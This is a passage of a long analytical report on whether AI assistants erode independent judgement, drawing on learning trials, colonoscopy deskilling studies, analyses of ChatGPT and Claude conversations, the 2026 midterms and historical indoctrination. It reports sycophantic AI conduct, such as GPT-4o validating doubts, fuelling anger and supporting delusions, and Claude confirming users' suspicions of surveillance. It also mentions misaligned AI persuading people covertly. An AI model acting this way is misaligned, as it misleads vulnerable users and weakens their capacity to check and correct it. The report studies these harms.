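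Plain chatbots do not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about a new topic with or without AI. In the March version, students with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, and the gain was still there on a second test a week later. According to a later version, the students also wrote an analytical essay on the topic, and they took both tests without AI. The benefit came partly from spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

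This suggests a way to reconcile the trials. In Turkey, each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so pupils who had the chatbot solve the practice problems skipped the work that would have prepared them. The undergraduates handed over some of the writing, which may have taught them less than the searching they did instead. If this is right, the effect on independent judgement depends on which part of the work people hand over. Someone who asks an assistant for the best articles for and against a pension law may end up judging the law better, while someone who asks it which side is right skips the part that exercises judgement.

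A person who never learned a skill must learn it from scratch later. A programmer might learn a new library in an afternoon, but catching up is harder for a pupil who never mastered fractions, because algebra builds on them. If a whole generation missed a skill, recovery would also depend on whether enough older people could still teach it, as in the toy model of fading skill.

### Doctors who already had the skill

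The best-known evidence that AI use can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. They compared those from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

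Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

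The study was not randomised, so patients who had a colonoscopy without AI before it was introduced may have differed from those who had one afterwards, or the season may have affected the results. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the study's cautious conclusion that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost a habit of attention more than a skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, mention an earlier finding that doctors move their eyes less across the screen when they use such software. A doctor who expects a box to appear around each growth may search less actively when there is no box. The habit of searching actively would presumably come back sooner than the ability to recognise a growth.

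Other studies of colonoscopy are more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, discusses a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that this result is hard to interpret because doctors may also improve or decline for other reasons over such a long period. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study followed only six doctors.

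Someone who loses a skill is probably better off than someone who never learned it, because relearning usually takes less time than learning and she may remember that she used to be better. Doctors also have detection rates that can alert them to a decline, but few people keep a comparable record of how well they judge the news.

### Losing the wish to check

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure effort separately from ability. In three experiments, 1,222 people in the United States worked on fractions or reading questions and could skip any problem without penalty. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

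| Final problems, without AI | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the loss. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, whose weaker members could get their answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. For reading, both differences were statistically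 significant.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. They had all done about equally well on the earlier test, but people who ask for hints may still differ in other ways from people who ask for answers.

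Skipping problems is an imperfect measure of unwillingness to think. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and some may have skipped problems because they were briefly annoyed at losing a useful tool. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after they lost the tool, so they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours. The control group had also done more fraction problems by themselves, and this extra practice could explain part of the gap in solved problems even if AI use didn't reduce motivation.

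Shen and Tamkin found related evidence by accident. In their first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings. These were paid crowd workers with little reason to care about the programming library, but many people who use an assistant at work are also trying to finish quickly. FutureEd uses "cognitive surrender" to describe students letting AI do the thinking that would have taught them something. It reports on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026 that has not yet been peer reviewed.

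Flattery could also weaken people's wish to check, by making them more certain that they are right. Liu and colleagues trace both flattery and the loss of skill to developers who optimise AI systems for users' immediate satisfaction. They cite *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People who depend on a flattering assistant might stop consulting friends who would contradict them. But to show a loss of independent judgement, researchers would have to find that flattered people check less afterwards, or check less well. Greater certainty alone would not show this, since people can be very sure of an opinion and still look up the figures.

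Losing the wish to check might be the easiest of these losses to reverse, because the ability is still there. A woman who loses money on her AI assistant's advice could start checking it the same day, but without such a shock she may see no reason to. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the loss could reinforce itself, because each task people hand over makes unaided work seem slower and more tedious, and so makes them more likely to hand over the next one. If this went on for years, the skill would probably fade as well.

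### Whether skill returns after the AI is gone

To show that people recover their unaided skill, researchers would have to measure it at least three times: before people use the AI, while they use it regularly, and some time after they stop. Pedersen and colleagues came closest, following 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

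The seven less experienced doctors found growths in 31.9% of patients before the AI was introduced, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, the rate after removal was no better than the rate before the AI. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. So neither group showed a lasting loss or gain.

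Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This is plausible, but the Norwegian study doesn't show that a loss occurred and then disappeared, because it did not measure how the doctors performed without AI during the middle phase. The software did not help the experienced doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

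The study was also too small to rule out moderate harm. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

None of these studies found a loss and then tested the same people again after a longer period without AI. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework showed a lasting deficit. The trial is evidence that a gap in learning can persist, but it doesn't show that people couldn't close the gap if they tried. The Polish centres could provide a more direct test by switching the software off for three months and repeating the count.

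Pilots faced a similar problem long before chatbots. According to Bastani and colleagues, overreliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots minimise their use of it. The aim was to maintain the skills pilots would need if the autopilot failed, rather than rely on restoring them later.

The recommendation is not evidence that practice preserves or restores a skill. But aviation has unusual advantages in trying, because pilots need licences, airlines can test them in simulators, and investigators look for the cause of a crash. Hospitals have some of these advantages. No one tests people who have stopped checking their assistants' summaries of the news, or investigates when they vote on the basis of a mistake.

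### Tutors that withhold the answer

Better design can prevent at least some of the loss. In the Turkish trial, the guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and pupils who had used it did about as well in the exam as the book group. The estimated difference was 0.4 points out of 100, with a margin of error from about 3 points worse to 2 points better. The safeguards removed most or all of the harm, but there was no sign that pupils learned more than they would have from books, although they believed they had done better.

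In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (2025), GPT-4 replaced ordinary homework for pupils learning English in four high-school classes. The pupils liked it, it did not reduce their learning, and one group learned significantly more. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of disadvantaged students, argues that AI can help students manage their own learning if it is designed to withhold answers and make them reflect on their approach.

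These results count against any claim that AI use must weaken judgement, but it is less clear how far they apply outside school. In Turkey, the tutor could give safe hints because teachers had supplied the correct solution to every practice problem, along with the mistakes pupils usually make. Nobody can supply such material for everything people ask about pensions or vaccines. An assistant could still ask what evidence its user has seen before it offers a verdict, but Liu and colleagues expect features of this kind to help only slightly, because users would still be tempted to hand over the work. The Turkish pupils could not switch to another chatbot to do this, because a teacher and another member of staff were in the room to make sure they used only the tutor.

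## What deployed systems have done so far

The experiments on persuasion and skill all took place in situations that researchers arranged. Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants outside experiments, and what happens to them could show whether the harms suggested by the experiments are occurring. This evidence is harder to interpret because people choose which assistant to use and what to ask it, and there is rarely a comparison group.

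### Variety in what people write to ChatGPT

In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, false beliefs become entrenched because people and AI learn from each other. The researchers looked for signs of this loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year, through a website that recorded them. If the loop exists, the variety of ideas in users' messages should decline, and the decline should speed up whenever a version of the model trained on more recent human data replaces the old one.

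To measure variety, the researchers used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and to pick out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They grouped similar concepts into clusters, and these into larger clusters, until everything belonged to a single tree. Two concepts are closely related if a small cluster contains both. The researchers' main measure, lineage diversity, is equivalent to

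D = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T

T is the size of the whole tree, and S is the size of the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If the smallest cluster containing each pair is the whole tree, T/S is always 1 and D is 1, the maximum. If that cluster always has 1,000 concepts, T/S is 1,000 and D is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, D is 0.

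This formula is very sensitive to repetition. If one pair in a thousand consists of the same concept twice and all other pairs are unrelated, the average of T/S is about 1,001, and D is again about 0.5. A fall in D could therefore mean that people's interests narrowed in general, or only that a few subjects, such as a war or an election, came up more often. Qiu and colleagues also tried other measures and selections of the data, partly to guard against such problems.

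Results for the first prediction were mixed. Moral, political and religious concepts became less varied among people using GPT-4, but more varied among people using the weaker GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more purposes, which would work against the loop.

The data supported the second prediction better. Each of the three times the website switched to a new version, the trend in the main measure of diversity turned downwards. The paper's abstract mentions "sudden but sustained drops", but the test was for a change in the trend's slope. For one of the three switches, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant decline. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for time, language and other differences. Diversity fell with each further update on all six measures, but the fall was statistically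 significant on only two, neither of them the main measure.

Slow changes, such as a different mix of users, should not change the trend on the day of a switch. The website also usually switched to a version after OpenAI had released it, so publicity about the release is an unlikely cause. But other things could have happened around three dates in one year, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

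A new version of the AI could also change what people write without any feedback loop. If it gave shorter answers to political questions, or refused more of them, users would send different follow-up messages after its release, and these might be more alike even if nobody's beliefs had changed. Researchers would have to compare versions trained with and without recent user data to separate the two explanations. For now, the analysis is weak evidence that people's ideas are converging, and it can't show whether they would diverge again if the AI's influence ended.

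### Claude conversations that could distort judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if a woman has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs before wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

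A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. Another copy of Claude rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. Confirming a user's delusion, for example, counted as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
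| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. The averages also depend on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. An assistant used mainly for personal advice might therefore have a much higher average.

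All of these rates are rough, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ratings they were compared with, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Most users in these conversations asked Claude for what it gave them, with questions like "what should I do" or "am I wrong". They usually accepted the answer and seldom argued. Distorted beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already suspected, for instance that relatives or the police were watching them, and rarely from invented facts. These users seem more like the woman who lets her assistant choose her morning news than like customers pressured by a salesman. Reducing flattery would therefore only partly help, as Anthropic acknowledges, because many people want someone else to decide for them.

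Some conversations contained signs that harm had occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of these users continued to hold the belief. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had done something that didn't fit their values, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted, and many of these users regretted it immediately. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

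Users can also rate conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and they rated those with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, ratings were above average if the user had adopted a false belief and below average if the user's actions or value judgements had been distorted. The method partly explains this difference, because the researchers identified distorted actions largely by the user's regret. But we would expect high ratings from people with false beliefs if the harm is self-sealing, meaning that those affected see nothing to complain about.

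These ratings matter for future models too, because developers often train models on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a system that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement. Having the system choose among up to 32 answers to each prompt barely changed the share of harmful answers, so it neither rewarded the behaviour, as users' ratings do, nor corrected it.

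The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Users also complain less about plain mistakes as models improve, so other problems make up a larger share of what they rate. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer but had fallen again by the end of the period.

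The study offers little evidence on step 3 of the argument for prevention, the claim that AI weakens the capacity to correct. Its definition of disempowerment covers what happens to people and deliberately leaves out whether they keep their abilities. The woman who sends a comment she doesn't agree with counts as disempowered even if she could have written a better one. The closest measure is severe dependence, which appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, for example when someone told Claude they couldn't get through the day without it. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether these people coped once they stopped using Claude.

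### Two attempts to withdraw a flattering chatbot

Correction could fail if users defend the system that harms them. OpenAI has unintentionally tested this twice by withdrawing versions of GPT-4o, a model that many people used in ChatGPT.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

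Users did not defend this version. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it flattered users excessively and even supported delusions, and growing concern among users and AI experts. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". So users' immediate reactions seem to have helped cause the problem that their complaints helped to end.

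The change was unusually easy to correct because it was sudden and obvious, people remembered how ChatGPT had answered them the week before, and OpenAI still had the earlier version. If flattery had increased gradually to the same level over two years, people would not have had such a clear contrast to notice. Restoring the earlier version also did not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking medication on ChatGPT's advice.

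In the second case, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed this decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). The model returned for paying subscribers only. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for responses meant to please users. OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers simply needed time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model.

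In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, in what Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calls a revolt in Fortune, but this time the company went ahead. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which is about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues mention. That share was small partly because users without a subscription had lost access months earlier.

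Users' protests therefore delayed the withdrawal by six months but did not prevent it. This is some evidence that a persuasive system can still be removed after people come to love it. But OpenAI wanted to remove GPT-4o, whereas the mechanism that would make a harm hard to reverse depends on users and owners being on the same side, as in the imaginary fight over the bill on AI companions. We can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done if GPT-4o had been its most profitable product.

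People who lost GPT-4o could switch to a newer model from the same company. The case shows that a company can retire one model, which is much easier than getting a society to rely less on AI. The protest over GPT-4o's retirement does not show that the model persuaded anyone to defend it, since people also complain when a television channel cancels their favourite series.

### The 2026 midterm elections

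The United States held midterm elections on 3 November 2026, after the most extensive political use of AI so far. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports Wesleyan Media Project estimates that campaigns and other groups had spent over $187 million on AI-generated ads. The project had found only about $50,000 of such spending in 2024. More than 90% of the 2026 money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

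An advertisement from Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, showed his opponent Abdul El-Sayed hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians. In Texas, an AI-generated video showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both Democrats won. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* adds that Democrats won nationally by a landslide, as many polls had predicted.

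Political strategists and analysts told reporters that the advertisements had not swayed voters in any memorable way, but this is their judgement, and no one seems to have measured the effect. Without the advertisements, Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if voters found the fakes offensive. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) reports that New York University's Center for Technology Policy suggested such advertisements probably do more to mobilise supporters or raise money than to change anyone's choice of candidate. That would fit the British petition experiments, in which AI got most of its extra signatures from people who already supported the cause.

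These advertisements are also a poor test of persuasive agents, because viewers can't ask a video questions. AI mainly made the advertisements cheaper to produce. One maker of campaign advertisements estimated that a scene which once cost $2 million to film now costs $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes political campaigns using chatbots that text voters, reply using material the campaign supplies, and sometimes try to change voters' minds. One company, Vector Political, sent over 3 million texts, and about 1.2% of them led to conversations, for a total of more than 35,000. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people conversed with his chatbot.

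By a rough calculation, this could have changed only a small number of votes. In the American experiment before the 2024 election, a conversation with a chatbot led about one person in 25 to change how they said they would vote. If the texting chatbots were as persuasive, Vector's 35,000 conversations would have changed about 1,400 votes across all its campaigns, and Parsi's would have changed 16. These estimates assume the effect didn't fade before election day. Conversations with people who already supported the candidate would have gained no votes.

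Few people replied, but according to Vector, 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for at least an hour, and one woman told the chatbot about her parents' racism, which she had never discussed with anybody. So these chatbots may have strongly influenced a few people without visibly affecting the result.

### The limits of attention and trust

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli asks why effects that are so clear in experiments are so hard to find elsewhere. Simon answers that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly notes that it is unclear whether people would choose to have the long, detailed discussions in which AI was most persuasive in its experiments.

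AI can write messages for almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people, which also limits how much they gain from it. Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Foreign propaganda had trouble reaching people too in 2026. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles.

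People who pay attention may still distrust what they see. A programmer in Dallas told NHPR that he remembered an advertisement as "so clearly fake", but could not recall what it was about. He took the use of AI as a sign that the campaign didn't care. The labelling experiments suggest that such distrust protects people less from written arguments. One Republican strategist expects even the pictures to be indistinguishable from real ones by 2028.

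Distrust also does harm. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the existence of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence as invented, and that a slow loss of trust in institutions may be a bigger threat than changed votes. A campaign that persuaded nobody could still make it harder for a society to correct its errors. Simon expects the limits on attention to hold back good uses of persuasion, which would include corrections, as well as bad ones.

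These obstacles are much smaller for an assistant that someone already consults every day, because it has their attention and they trust it at least enough to keep asking. Even so, the covert chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment hardly changed people's political views. We learned from the midterms that campaigns have trouble reaching strangers with AI, but we learned little about what the assistants voters chose for themselves were doing in the meantime.

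### How slow influence could show itself

If assistants did change people's views slowly, the change might be hard to notice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI with wide reach could influence the friends and news sources a person would use to check its claims. Some influence also stays secret. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, told CNA that people targeted by foreign campaigns have an incentive not to publicise it.

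How much a normal election should reassure us depends on how likely we thought AI influence was to make it look abnormal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that assistants are slowly changing political views. They also think an election would look normal 90% of the time with such influence, and always without it. A normal election should then lower their estimate only to about 18%. Someone who had predicted that AI advertisements would swing the midterms should change their mind much more.

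But an undetectable influence would be indistinguishable from no influence, so people who believe in slow influence need to say what evidence would reveal it. For example, if two assistants lean opposite ways on rent control but not on immigration, their users' views should gradually diverge on rent control but not on immigration. A general change in public mood would not produce this pattern.

People who choose different assistants probably already differ, so the best test would randomly assign people to versions of an assistant and survey them over months or years. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points. Researchers would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, or fewer if they knew everyone's earlier opinions. That is a lot for a university but a tiny share of a popular assistant's users. Qiu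 and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run such experiments, and suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

Researchers also need records that go back far enough to show slow changes. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to look for a trend in conversations that users had rated. Keeping all conversations longer would make slow changes easier to find but would also expose people's most private conversations to leaks and misuse. Companies could instead keep old models available for testing. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI still offers GPT-4o to software developers, so anyone can ask it and its successors the same political questions and compare their slant.

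Testing step 3 would take more than data on opinions. Companies could measure how often users open the sources an assistant cites and how often they challenge its wrong answers. Assistants already make mistakes, so companies would not need to plant any. If the same people became less likely to challenge equally obvious errors over several years, that would be fairly direct evidence that they were losing the ability or the wish to check.

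## Historical cases of indoctrination and recovery

No society has yet come under the control of persuasive AI, so nobody can observe one recovering. But governments have controlled what whole populations read, heard and learned at school, and researchers have measured what happened to people's beliefs when that control changed hands, ended or became easy to avoid. Four studies from Germany and China, which had unusually good comparison groups, suggest that a society recovers more easily if the controlling source loses power, new generations grow up without it, outsiders hold other beliefs, records survive, and people have a reason to look at them.

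### When control of the radio changed hands

Until 1929, German radio broadcast concerts, plays and lectures, and almost no politics. Then the government began to use it against extremist parties and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these two changes to estimate how much radio affected votes. They calculated signal strength in each district from the terrain and the transmitters' position and power, then compared the growth of the Nazi vote in districts with good and poor reception.

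Radio reduced the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled it. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio, the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. After the Nazis took control, five weeks of their broadcasts reversed the effect of more than three years of hostile ones, raising the party's vote in March 1933 from an estimated 41.0% to 43.9%.

These effects are modest, and the 1933 estimate is less certain because the Nazis were by then also arresting opponents and attacking their meetings. But the quick reversal suggests that radio's effect on voters depended on continued broadcasts, which would make recovery easier. However, the government had made radio a political tool to defend democracy, and the Nazis were able to take over a working system.

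Control over an AI assistant could change hands even faster. A company can change its assistant's instructions for every user within hours, and OpenAI began to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users after three days. But this helps recovery only if someone who can make the change wants to, and very capable AI might remove the usual causes of a regime's end. A model that anyone can download is also harder to shut down than a transmitter.

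The effect of Nazi radio also depended on what listeners already believed. Once the Nazis had consolidated power, their broadcasts increased antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. The effects were strongest in places with a history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues identified partly from records of massacres in 1348–1350. In places with a sizable Jewish community but no such history, the broadcasts reduced both deportations and letters.

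This backlash may have been possible because radio could not adapt its message to each listener. An AI agent could avoid repelling people by fitting its message to each person's existing beliefs. In the British experiments, personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, but the experiments did not test whether tailoring the message would prevent a backlash against one this extreme.

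### What people learned as children

Radio seems to have mattered less for beliefs that lasted a lifetime. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 with 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to all three questions asked only about Jews, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4% of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s, which was more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. The youngest of the 1930s group were only six when the regime fell, more than half a century before the surveys.

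Voigtländer and Voth found that this difference was no larger in towns with more radios, as it should have been if radio had caused it. They also found no such pattern for cinema seats or Nazi party members. They conclude that schools and the Hitler Youth were probably responsible, since these reached children everywhere. They could not test this directly because no region kept its old schools. People born in the 1930s also shared other experiences, such as bombing and hunger, that might have affected their views.

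In Germany, people born after 1950 were only about a third as likely to be committed antisemites as those born in the 1930s. Much of the country's recovery therefore seems to have come from new generations being taught differently. Many of the people the Nazis indoctrinated may also have changed their minds, but nobody asked them the same questions in 1945, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

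Antisemitism partly persisted in later generations. In towns where people born in the 1930s were especially antisemitic, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were too. The pattern held when Voigtländer and Voth controlled for how each town voted before the First World War. Their earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), reports evidence that parents passed such attitudes on to their children.

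A daily AI tutor or companion is more like a school than a radio, because it can accompany a child for years. If children learned from the same assistants as their parents, they would also be less likely to bring new beliefs into society. However, a ministry could replace a slanted AI tutor in every classroom at once, whereas a new government usually has to keep most of the teachers it inherits. The Nazis also had much more than a tutor, since they controlled the whole curriculum, compulsory youth groups, books and films, and they punished dissent.

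### Living with people who believed something else

East and West Germans lived under the same governments before the war, but only East Germans lived under communism from 1945 to 1990. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used this division to examine whether a political system changes what people want from the state. In 1997 and 2002, the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey, asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to say mainly or only the state, even after adjusting for income and other differences. The gap was largest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest.

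The gap had narrowed by the second survey. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept shrinking at the same rate. They attributed about a third of the change to older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest to people changing their minds.

Migration could have biased the comparison. About 3 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If they disliked state control more than those who stayed, the remaining East Germans would have favoured the state more than West Germans did, even if communism had changed nobody's views. But a gap caused by migration would not have shrunk as the same individuals got used to the new system. Wanting a generous state is also not a mistake, so the study measures how long a regime's influence lasts rather than how long it takes to correct an error.

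The forecast of 20 to 40 years now looks optimistic. When the survey repeated its five questions in 2017, the east-west gap had narrowed significantly on only one of them since 2002. On support for the sick, the gap had shrunk by 1.5 percentage points in 15 years, to 9.8 points, and at that pace would take another 98 years to close. Among young people born after reunification, those with eastern parents also favoured state support more than those with western parents.

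We would expect fast change followed by very slow change if part of an influence fades and part of it stays. Even two surveys five years apart gave a misleading forecast here, so follow-ups a month after a chatbot conversation may mislead too. But the regions also continued to differ in other ways. For example, unemployment was higher in the east, which explains some of the gap.

East Germans had unusual outside help in changing their minds. West Germany had courts, newspapers, parties and universities that the communist government had never controlled, and after reunification the east adopted West Germany's political and economic system. After the Nazis' defeat in 1945, outside help came from the armies that occupied Germany.

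Such outsiders might not exist if most of the world used the same few AI models, whereas the two German regimes controlled only part of the world. This is probably the best reason to think that capture by AI could last longer than capture by a dictatorship.

Competition between AI companies could make recovery easier. East Germany built a wall to keep its citizens from the West, but someone who doubts an AI assistant today can ask a competing one the same question in less than a minute. This helps only if the two assistants don't share the same slant, and the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested often did. Models from countries with different laws and politics may differ more, especially on questions on which their governments disagree.

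### Evidence that nobody looks at

Even when outsiders' evidence is easy to reach, people may not look at it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this in an experiment with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They gave a random selection of the students free software for 18 months that let them visit foreign websites blocked by the Chinese government. Only 55% of the students who received just the software activated it, and almost none of them read blocked news sites. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free subscription to a video service activated it within a week.

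Nearly all the students already knew that the government censored the internet. Chen and Yang think an important reason students weren't interested in foreign news was that they underestimated what they could learn from it. They therefore encouraged some students to read it for four months. For the first two months, they sent newsletters that introduced foreign news sites and pointed out differences from domestic coverage, but the newsletters had little effect. Then they set four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and paid $2.50 for each correct answer.

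The students who received both the software and the encouragement continued to read the site for more than a year after the quizzes ended. Their reading time increased by only 3.4 minutes a week on average, but by the end they knew more about censored events, and their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. About 23% paid to keep the software when the free period ended. The experiment can't show whether their new views would have lasted without continued access to foreign news.

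Surviving records seem to have helped as well. The encouraged students also spent more time on Wikipedia, where Chen and Yang think they probably learned about past protests that Chinese media do not mention. A society that relied on AI would have an advantage here, because digital records are easy to copy and an assistant can search them in seconds. In the laboratory, a chatbot with the relevant facts could undo a false belief within minutes. But if the people writing the records used the same faulty assistants, recent records could repeat the assistants' errors, and older records would be more useful for finding those errors.

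A new source does not necessarily make people's beliefs more accurate. When Chen and Yang asked students to predict where the Shanghai stock index would end the year, the encouraged students guessed about 260 points too low on average, while those who had not been encouraged guessed only about 60 points too high. Foreign media can even help a regime. Chen and Yang cite Kern and Hainmueller (2009), who found that watching West German television made East Germans more supportive of their own government.

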